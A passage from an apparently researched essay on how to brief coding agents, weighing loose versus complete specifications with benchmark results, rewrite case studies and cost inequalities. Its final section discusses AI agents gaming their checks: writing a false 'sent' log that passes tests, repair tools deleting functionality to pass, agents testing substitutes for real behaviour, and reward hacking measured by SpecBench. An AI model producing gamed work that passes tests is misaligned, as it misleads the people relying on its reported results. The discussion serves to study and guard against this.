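where *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, *J* is 1 if the run actually succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the success rate with the complete brief. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints rises only from zero to 3.2%. Since agents with complete briefs succeed about 76% of the time, the second figure implies that they asked a question in roughly one run in 25 when constraints were missing. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas an agent that is missing a prohibition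 can carry on working. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the constraints first.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question brings out everything missing from the brief. The benchmark also covers only facts that its designers already knew, so it can measure how much a principal can lose by not mentioning something, but not how much people discover through use.

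### How far the premise holds, and what speed changes

The first premise is that people must see something before they know much of what they want. This is false for requirements that the agent can find in the records or that the manager would state if asked. It is true for requirements that the manager can recognise but not describe, although the manager may only need to see a page of sample messages. The premise is too weak for requirements that only use will reveal, because the manager has to see how patients respond to the program as well as what it looks like.

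It is unclear how much of a typical brief falls into each group. Brooks, Nuseibeh, and Parnas and Clements argued mainly from experience and did not count the requirements in each group. Ralph, writing in 2010, knew of no experiment comparing the traditional sequence of phases with other methods.

By Brooks's reasoning, a tool that eliminates a share *a* of the effort in a job makes the whole job at most 1/(1 − *a*) times faster, so a tenfold gain requires eliminating nine-tenths of the effort. Brooks applied this to the labour of expressing a design in a programming language, which he thought was already the smaller part of the work. Coding agents also do much of the design and testing, so they can save more effort than he allowed for. But if a job used to take 40 hours of programming and 10 hours of the manager's time for answering questions and judging results, an agent that reduced the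 programming to nothing would make the job five times faster, and the manager's 10 hours would remain.

Fast building helps most when the manager needs to see something, because an agent can produce five working variants in an afternoon. It also helps the agent discover technical limits, such as the noon export. It helps little with facts the manager would have given if asked, since asking doesn't require a build. Fast building can let a trial start sooner, but a two-week trial with real patients still takes two weeks.

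## What a late change costs when the builder is fast

The second premise of the argument for a loose brief is that rework takes little effort. For decades, software engineers believed that a mistake in the requirements took perhaps a hundred times more effort to correct once customers were using the program than while it was still a sentence in a document. If that is still true, the clinic's manager should spend a morning on the specification before the agent writes anything.

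### Boehm's curve

The belief comes mainly from Barry Boehm, who also did much to spread the waterfall diagram. Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and charted it in a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart plots the cost of fixing a fault against the phase in which the team fixes it, and on large projects that cost rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the chart's data to large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. A second chart in Boehm's book covers only mistakes in the requirements and shows a fortyfold rise by acceptance testing.

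The usual explanation for why late changes take more effort is that later work depends on earlier work. Suppose the clinic's specification says "text every patient" when the manager meant "every patient who has agreed to texts". Correcting the sentence takes a minute. Once the program is running, somebody also has to change the code, the tests and the reception desk's instructions.

The evidence for the curve is weaker than its reputation suggests. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources that drew on real projects, and nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. The four original studies did not publish their data points, and two of them leave it unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were invented examples.

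At workshops on software faults, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between fixing a fault after delivery and fixing it early on large projects, but they did not supply the raw figures. Boehm's data from 1980 showed a smaller increase for small projects. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. The increase seems to depend on the size of the system and the seriousness of the fault.

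Kent Beck, a signatory of the agile manifesto, thought the cost of a late change also depended on how the team worked. In *Extreme Programming Explained* (2000), he argued that simple designs, automated tests and constant small improvements to the code could keep late changes cheap, so that a team could postpone decisions until it knew more. Menzies and colleagues cite the book for this aim but found little data on whether agile methods achieve it. However, a team of 50 that used Beck's method reported that rework became increasingly expensive as its program grew towards 500,000 lines over three years.

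### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect themselves on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their own tasks and record when each fault arose and when someone removed it. The researchers grouped faults by the phase in which they arose, then compared the time it took to deal with them in later phases, including the time to recognise the fault, fix it and check the fix. The table gives median minutes per fault.

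| Fault arose in | First review | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Only one difference was statistically significant. Faults from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately. The researchers concluded that delay did not consistently or substantially increase the effort of fixing a fault.

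The result is strong evidence against a general hundredfold rise, but weaker evidence that delay does not lengthen fixes at all. Mistakes in requirements took about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review. At the 90th percentile, they took 42 minutes in the first review and 126 in system testing. The times varied so widely that statistical tests could not distinguish these increases from chance. The largest ratio in the paper's tables is 3, although a passage on the study's limits gives increases of 2.16 to 4.37, which do not match the tables.

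The projects were also small, with a median of six people, two months and about 4,200 lines of code. They all followed a careful process, and the teams removed 44% of the faults before coding began. Most importantly, the data stops at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older charts already rise steeply before delivery, so finding no rise in that period is evidence against them. That is a fair objection to the charts, but the data still doesn't show what happens when a fault reaches users.

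Even so, the study gives some support to the second premise. Human programmers on small projects could fix a misunderstanding late, though still before release, with far less extra effort than Boehm described. An agent should reduce that effort further, but a wrong version causes other problems besides the need for repair.

### When extra specification pays

A simple inequality separates the parts. Suppose the manager could spend *S* more hours on the specification before building starts, and this would lower the chance of a wrong build by *p*. A wrong build costs *R* hours of rework and *V* hours of finding the fault. There is also a chance *m* that the fault does harm before anyone corrects it, and *H* is the size of that harm, converted into hours. The extra specification pays when

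*S* < *p*(*R* + *V* + *mH*).

Time here means hours of people's time, not the agent's running time. In the invented figures below, the manager would spend three extra hours (*S* = 3), which would cut the chance of a wrong build by 30 percentage points (*p* = 0.3), and finding a fault takes two hours (*V* = 2).

| Builder | *R* | *mH* | *p*(*R* + *V* + *mH*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
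| Human programmer, no harm | 40 | 0 | 12.6 | Specify |
| Agent, no harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Loose brief |
| Agent, 20% chance of 100 hours' harm | 0.5 | 20 | 6.75 | Specify |

With a human programmer, three hours of specification saves an expected 12.6 hours, so the manager should do it. With an agent it saves only 45 minutes, so the manager should send the short request and look at the result. In the third row, the agent still repairs the program in half an hour, but the program might text patients who have opted out, and the clinic might spend 100 hours dealing with complaints, so the manager should again write the specification first.

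Rework makes up 40 of the 42 hours at stake in the first row, whereas finding the fault takes two of the two and a half hours in the second. If the agent could rebuild the program instantly, the expected saving in the second row would fall only from 0.75 hours to 0.6. Faster building therefore matters little here unless somebody also finds faults faster, and the manager has limited time to look for them.

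With these figures, the better choice changes when the hours at stake reach *S*/*p*, which is 10. The agent's rework and the manager's checking account for 2.5 of those hours, so specifying saves time on average once the expected harm exceeds 7.5 hours. If a bad release would lose the clinic 100 hours, the threshold is a 7.5% chance of one. The manager can also lower that chance without writing a longer brief, by having the first version text only an invented patient. Then *m* is close to zero and the loose brief is again the better choice.

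Agents can also lower *S*. An agent could read the clinic's records, draft the specification and ask the manager to correct it. If that took half an hour of the manager's time and prevented as many wrong builds as the three-hour version, specifying would be worthwhile even in the second row, because 0.5 is less than 0.75. Faster agents therefore don't necessarily make loose briefs the better choice overall, since they also make specifications quicker to write.

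The value of *p* depends on what is missing. One question could reveal that texts must not name the psychiatric department, so *p* is high for very little *S*. No amount of writing would have revealed that the clinic needed to offer its free evening slots to the waiting list, so *p* there is close to zero. *R* and *V* can also grow if nobody spots the fault for several rounds. If the clinic has already charged patients based on a false log, dealing with those charges takes more work than correcting the log.

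### Two large programs rebuilt in 2026

Reworking a small program could plausibly take half an hour. Two projects in 2026 showed what agents could do with very large ones. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) notes that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. It argues that AI has changed the economics, and lists recent rewrites at companies including Shopify, X and Discord.

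Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

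The computing bill was about $165,000. At $100 an hour, that would buy 1,650 hours of an engineer's time, while three engineers would work roughly 5,400 hours in a year. The saving in people's time is much larger than the saving in money, so an inequality that counts only hours overstates the agent's advantage on a job of this size.

Before the conversion, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should translate, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before converting the rest. For each piece of new code, two other copies of Claude looked for reasons it was wrong. Bun's existing tests didn't depend on the language the program was written in, so the team could run them unchanged. On one system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

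The old program and its tests served as the specification. Sumner had started Bun in 2021, and the old code contained five years of discoveries about what its users needed. The agents had to reproduce that behaviour, a much clearer task than finding out what a clinic wants from its reminders. The rewrite is good evidence that *R* can be low when the requirements are settled and a large set of tests can detect mistakes. It provides little evidence about rework when the principal has changed their mind and no test yet covers what they now want.

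Even with those advantages, Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a check that also performed a necessary step. Zig ran the step in every version of the program, but Rust ran it only in the version programmers use for testing. In the version released to users, a tool for web developers stopped updating pages properly. The full test suite had passed before the team merged the new code, so passing it was not enough to show that the old behaviour had survived.

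Checking also took longer than writing. By early July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) notes that on 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun still had no new numbered release. The project's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Lockwood is openly sceptical of the claims made for the rewrite, and the bot's proposals may not all concern the rewrite. The Rust version was also already in use, since Willison (2026) found a preview of it in an installed copy of Claude Code. The delay is better evidence of a large *V* than of a failed rewrite.

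GitHub took a more gradual route when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Here too, an existing program defined what the new one had to do. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineers made the change in 128 batches and kept releasing the product throughout. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) puts the computing bill at roughly $120,000 and adds that no human read all the new code. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer, Stephen Toub, and a team of agents, but Jovanović points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. The summary of Toub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026),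 says that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

The two projects change the case for planning in one respect. Sumner writes that, until very recently, choosing a programming language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), went further, calling Rust "expendable" because Bun could apparently move to another language in a week or two. A team that can reverse such a choice has less reason to spend months on it at the start. The clinic's manager can let the agent pick the language and save the questions for what patients will receive.

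### Corrections that arrive in the middle of a run

The principal can also supply a missing fact before the agent finishes, either because they remember it or because the agent asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing matters. The study tested four models in more than 6,000 runs on 84 task variants from three benchmarks, each variant with necessary information removed. One model attempted only one of the benchmarks.

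In some runs the agent had complete instructions, and in others it never learned the missing fact. In the rest, it received the fact partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". The researchers timed the message by the number of actions the same model needed when it had complete instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, so a principal who gets a single attempt should expect a lower success rate.

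| When the agent learned the fact | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start (complete brief) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
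| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that agents complete with various software tools, learning the goal early was worth almost as much as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through it was worth nothing. Facts about the input, such as where to find the data, lost their value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. The difference makes sense because an agent that doesn't know which database table to use can narrow the possibilities by searching, while one that has wrongly assumed a file format builds everything after that around the mistake.

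Gulati and colleagues express the idea as an inequality:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

VOI(*t*), the value of information, is how much the missing fact improves the chance of success if it arrives at time *t*. The commitment *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that fact. If 60% of them did, the fact can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. This limit assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. That is true of a text message the clinic has already sent, but an agent can usually delete a file and write it again. The researchers did not measure *C* directly, so the limit explains the pattern in their results, but those results do not test it.

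Late answers worked much better on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair faults in real code, a task closer to a coding agent's work. Agents missing a constraint had a success rate of 0.68 when they were told it 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when they were never told. Late information about the goal helped even more. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The clearest support for that claim is the MCP-Atlas result for inputs, where success fell to 0.25 at 90%, below the 0.33 for agents that never got the fact.

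None of these curves is precise. The MCP-Atlas result for goals comes from 18 combinations of a task and a model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 is seven fewer successes. The SWE-Bench Pro groups contain between 12 and 31 combinations. Some of the tasks in that benchmark took only one action with complete instructions, and for those the message arrived at the same moment in all five conditions. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents did so badly even with complete instructions that the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference.

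The researchers also measured how often agents asked for the missing fact themselves, in 100 sessions for each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are probably higher than they would be without prompting, because the instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to ask for it. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by then. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask more often or sooner. A principal who knows the goal should still state it without waiting to be asked.

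The experiment did not test stopping the run and starting again with the missing fact in the brief, an option that fast agents make attractive. Restarting would lose very little work. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the fact at 90% had taken about ten actions that an agent with complete instructions would have avoided. On MCP-Atlas, agents that knew the goal from the start succeeded about twice as often as those that learned it late. If the agent has changed nothing outside its own workspace, a manager who remembers the goal late would probably do better to start a new run than to correct the old one.

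## Complete instructions against staged ones: the experiments

The third premise of the argument for a loose brief is that agents can turn successive corrections into a working whole. If the clinic's manager sends ten corrections, the final version has to satisfy all ten. The results of recent experiments seem to conflict. Coding agents completed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages, but chat models did much worse when users spread an instruction over several messages.

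### The same requirements, delivered three ways

The most direct comparison comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks based on 34 existing software projects. One task adds features to the drawing program Excalidraw. The user first asks for a "Grow" menu on each shape, then asks for the menu to create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow, and then asks for the arrow to follow when someone drags either shape. Three later requests add shape conversion, blurring and clipping.

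Twelve models attempted every task in each of the benchmark's three ways of delegating, for 2,196 runs. The agent had a single session when it received all the requirements at once, and one response per stage when they came in stages. When it also received failure reports, it could make up to two corrections per stage. All runs used Claude Code, the same starting code and the same final tests. A run succeeded only if everything the user had requested worked and the project's original features still did.

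| Model | Everything at once | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models did better with staged instructions than with complete ones, and better still when failure reports were added. Staging added 11.3 percentage points on average (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6), and the reports added another 12.4 (8.3 to 17.1).

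This favorable result may not extend to a loose brief, because the people who wrote each task knew the whole target before the first request. They worked out which requirements depended on which, ordered the stages accordingly, and had a reference solution built stage by stage to confirm that the order worked. Later requests added requirements but never reversed earlier ones. The closest precedent is the Trident submarine project, which also began with a large specification. A manager who learns what the clinic needs from patients' complaints won't learn it in such a convenient order, and may have to withdraw some earlier requests.

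Giving the agent every requirement at once also assumed an unusually well-informed principal. The researchers examined 147 groups of later requirements to see what an agent could have inferred from the earlier requests. They judged that 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made from those requests. The earlier requests suggested the general direction of 42 groups, but settled the behaviour of only 16 well enough for an agent to build it early at little risk. A real principal might not have known the other requirements at the start either. FeatureLoop therefore compares two ways of handing over a known list, and does not show which approach helps people find out what belongs on it.

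It does show that agents seldom work out the full list of requirements themselves. In the staged runs without failure reports, the agent's first response met all the final requirements in only 14 of 732 cases. When failure reports were available and the user stated a requirement that depended on new information, agents met it on the first attempt 77.3% of the time.

### More turns and more computing

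Agents given staged instructions may also have done better because they did more work. An average run used 6.9 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with complete instructions, 12.1 million with staged ones, and 17.8 million with failure reports. The relative increase was much larger for GPT-6 Astra, which used 1.55 million tokens with complete instructions and 8.22 million with staged ones.

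GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too early when it had complete instructions. The experiment included no runs in which it was told several times to reread the requirements and check its work, and none in which it received everything at once and then got failure reports. One staged run used enough tokens for five attempts with complete instructions. Because the experiment did not compare the two approaches at equal effort, it cannot show how much of the 11.3 points came from the staging itself.

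Grok 4.6's results hint that staging does help. With staged instructions it completed 23 tasks instead of 17, using only 19% more tokens (2.29 million against 1.93 million). Six tasks is a small margin, but it is plausible that an agent overlooks less of a large job when it deals with one new requirement at a time than when it has to attend to everything at once.

The benefit also varied with the kind of software. For libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, completion rose from 50.0% with all the instructions given at once to 83.3% in stages and 90.5% with reports. For browser applications, it rose only from 26.2% to 27.4% and 31.0%. Peter Steinberger relies most on short requests for user interfaces, so the browser result counts against the loose brief. However, that result rests on only seven tasks, and Steinberger watches the screen as the agent works, which nobody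 did here.

### When a stage goes wrong

The third premise depends more on what happens after a failure than on overall completion, which includes many runs where nothing needed correcting. Agents failed 733 stages on the first attempt and then received a report. Only 113 of those stages (15.4%) became fully correct within two corrections, 95 after the first and 18 after the second.

That figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because one unrepaired fault can cause every later stage of the same task to fail, and each failure is counted. Of the 363 runs in which the agent received at least one report, 100 succeeded, or about 28%. The remaining 369 runs succeeded without any report. That is close to the 378 successes in the staged version without reports, so the reports probably account for most of the later gain.

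Repairs could also be incomplete or temporary. When agents repaired a single failed requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet in about a fifth of cases. Of the 642 working requirements that the researchers rechecked, 73 (11.4%) later failed. All 57 of GPT-6 Astra's working requirements still worked, while 13 of Grok 4.6's 46 failed. In one task, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report and then introduced an error in the second. The error persisted through the remaining four stages while the agent kept adding features.

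In 198 of the 263 runs that failed despite the reports, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what a user would do or tested a substitute. For example, an internal routine for merging data could pass the agent's own test while the live service still behaved the old way. The clinic would have the same problem if the agent tested the rule about cancelled appointments in isolation but the program that sends the texts never used it.

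The failure reports were more dependable than most people's complaints because they came from tests of the stated requirements. A separate model turned the test results into plain descriptions of what a user would see. The clinic's manager would miss some of those faults. But each report described at most two problems, and the agent got only two corrections per stage, whereas a patient manager could explain more and try again.

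### Agents that extend their own code

FeatureLoop agents worked inside established projects whose overall structure someone else had chosen. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents started with an empty folder and had to build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints that each add requirements. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

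Each checkpoint began a new session. The agent saw the new specification and its existing code, but none of the earlier conversation. It never saw the held-out tests, and nobody told it what had failed.

None of the 15 models completed a single problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This strict score includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one edge case missed at the start can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed 66.8% when the researchers counted only tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly described or showed. Agents usually built the main feature but missed less obvious cases.

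These scores probably understate what current agents can do, since GPT 5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra and the other models in FeatureLoop. The researchers also discarded problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt. More importantly, no agent in this experiment received all the checkpoints at once, so the low scores cannot show that staging caused the failures.

The experiment is more useful for showing what repeated additions do to code. Orlanski and colleagues measured structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity collects in a few complicated functions. They started with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision, such as an "if". They then gave each function *f* a mass:

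mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the clinic's program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent keeps adding new rules to the large function, erosion will rise.

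The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven options with almost identical blocks of code instead of writing one shared function.

The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the open-source projects, and it rose over time in 53% of those projects. The difference in average erosion is large, but the researchers' claim that agents' code also deteriorates about five times faster is less certain. It compares one checkpoint with the interval between randomly chosen versions of a human project, and the two may involve very different amounts of work.

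It is also unclear how much harm the erosion did. It had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but the programs had also grown. Tangled code may still cause trouble over years of maintenance, which an experiment with three to eight checkpoints can't measure.

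Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid common kinds of sloppy code reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but also lowered the strict pass rate from 14.8% to 9.2%. Telling it to plan before coding reduced erosion to 0.29 and the pass rate to 8.2%. Across the models tested, neither instruction reliably stopped the code from getting worse. However, the agent could plan only for the current checkpoint, so the experiment did not test the effect of knowing later requirements in advance.

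### One question in several pieces

The strongest evidence against staged instructions comes from chat models. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function, querying a database and solving a maths problem. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then explained over later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

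In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. The models' best results fell only modestly, but the models became much less reliable. For the same instruction, the gap between a model's good and bad runs averaged about 50 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller test of two models, splitting the instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

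The published version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that each staged conversation received the score of its best answer. A model could answer after every message and needed to be right only once, whereas a model given the complete instruction had a single attempt. The staged version still did worse in these experiments, despite the extra attempts.

The researchers also tried some ways of repeating the information. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

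| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second row rules out the explanation that dividing the instruction lost or garbled some of it. In the fourth row, GPT-4o had the same list by the end of the conversations as in the second row, but it scored 76.6 instead of 90.9. The only difference was that it also had the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers after the user had supplied the missing facts.

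According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost just 10% to 20%.

Training may be able to remove this weakness. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a divided instruction as they would to the complete one. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misread the user's intent. That explanation fits the table, where GPT-4o solved most of the problems when it saw all the facts together.

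### Why staging helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

The main difference is that FeatureLoop's stages were mostly increments, while Laban and colleagues' messages were fragments of a single requirement. A model cannot answer the snowball question from the first message, so anything it calculates before the last fact arrives is a guess that it must later abandon. The first Excalidraw request, by contrast, is for a menu that an agent can build and test, and the menu will still be needed when the sixth request arrives.

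Laban and colleagues anticipated this distinction. They call a conversation "episodic" if each message contains a self-contained subtask, and argue that tests built from such conversations make models look better than they are. FeatureLoop is only partly episodic, because a later feature often has to work with earlier ones, as clipping does with blur in Excalidraw. But 32 of its 147 groups of later requirements had little in common with the preceding request except the project. For example, one task combines checking a web server's modules with formatting durations.

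The size of the job matters too. Chat models with complete instructions scored about 90 on several of the tasks, so dividing the work could hardly have raised their scores. FeatureLoop agents with complete instructions finished only 40.3% of their tasks, which left much more room for improvement.

Coding agents can also discover their mistakes by running the program, reading the error and inspecting the files, whereas the chat models had only the conversation. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the 39% figure as evidence that models commit to early interpretations, but not as an estimate of the loss in coding work. Gulati and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since late information was more useful to agents repairing real code than to agents doing short tasks with other tools.

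The age of the models explains less. Laban's team still found a 33% loss with newer models, so agents in 2026 probably still have the problem. An experiment that gave the same agents the same task both as fragments and as increments, with equal numbers of turns, would show how much each difference contributes.

FeatureLoop and *SlopCodeBench* conflict less than their scores suggest. *SlopCodeBench* used older models and programs that were harder to extend. Its problems averaged 5.4 stages against FeatureLoop's 3.4, and its agents lost the conversation history at every checkpoint. FeatureLoop did not measure erosion, so some of its successful runs may have left equally tangled code.

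The clinic manager can use the distinction between fragments and increments to divide up a brief. The rule about patients who have opted out belongs in the first message, because it changes whom the program should text. The request for a monthly count of reminders can come in a later one, because the program can send texts correctly without it.

Laban's team also favours restarting after a basic misunderstanding, and recommends first asking the model to summarise all the requests, then starting the new conversation with that summary. For coding, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises rewriting the accepted decisions, constraints and open questions as one specification before restarting. The written specification is essential because a new session alone removes the old requirements along with the old mistakes. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents started each checkpoint in a new session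 with only the latest specification, and had to infer everything else from their own code.

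## Whether more iterations correct gamed work

Agents that received requirements in stages, along with failure reports, could repair some faults because failed tests had exposed them. Gamed work passes its tests, so it produces no failure report. The fourth premise of the argument for a loose brief is that later rounds still expose the faults in gamed work.

More rounds help only if they bring new information about what the program does or what the clinic wants. The clinic's manager could count the "sent" lines in the false log every morning for a month, and the test would pass every time even though no texts went out. If the manager instead booked an invented appointment under their own phone number and no text arrived, that one round would expose the fault.

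Suppose five successive rounds each use a new, independent check with a 30% chance of exposing the false log. The probability that the log goes undetected through all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five rounds instead repeat a check that the log has already passed, it is certain to go undetected. Repeating a check is still useful for catching regressions.

### Why a fixed check favours gamed work

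Agents often make several attempts and keep one that passes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *g*, and wrong but good enough to pass with probability *f*. The share of passing attempts that are correct is then

*g*/(*g* + *f*),

however many attempts the agent makes. On an easy task with *g* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.05, that share is 86%. On a hard task with *g* = 0.02 and the same *f*, it is 29%. A single attempt at the hard task has a 5% chance of producing a fake that passes. If the agent makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 37%, while the chance of ending up with a correct program rises only from 2% to 15%.

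Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in practice. They had models of that time attempt short programming exercises, used a limited set of tests to choose which attempt to keep, and then checked that attempt with a more thorough set. After subtracting a penalty for each wrong program accepted, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

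Work can be gamed without anyone intending it. Early programs for automatic bug repair generated many changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed the developers' tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues in which 92% to 98% of the repairs from three such tools passed the tests without being a good general fix. According to *Astor* (2018), the vast majority of these tools' repairs simply deleted functionality. If the clinic's program crashed on cancelled appointments, such a tool might delete the code that reads cancellations, and a test that checked only for crashes would pass.

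An imperfect check can still select the best version. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a check overrates every version by the same amount, the best one still scores highest. If it overrates some versions more than others, selection favours those versions. In an example from Wahi's earlier work, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

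### What SpecBench measured

Researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when it raises an agent's score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 30 programming tasks, whose reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

For each task, an agent receives a written specification, a skeleton of the program and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. The held-out tests check the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The reference program passes both sets, so an agent could in principle do so too. The researchers define the gap as

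gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

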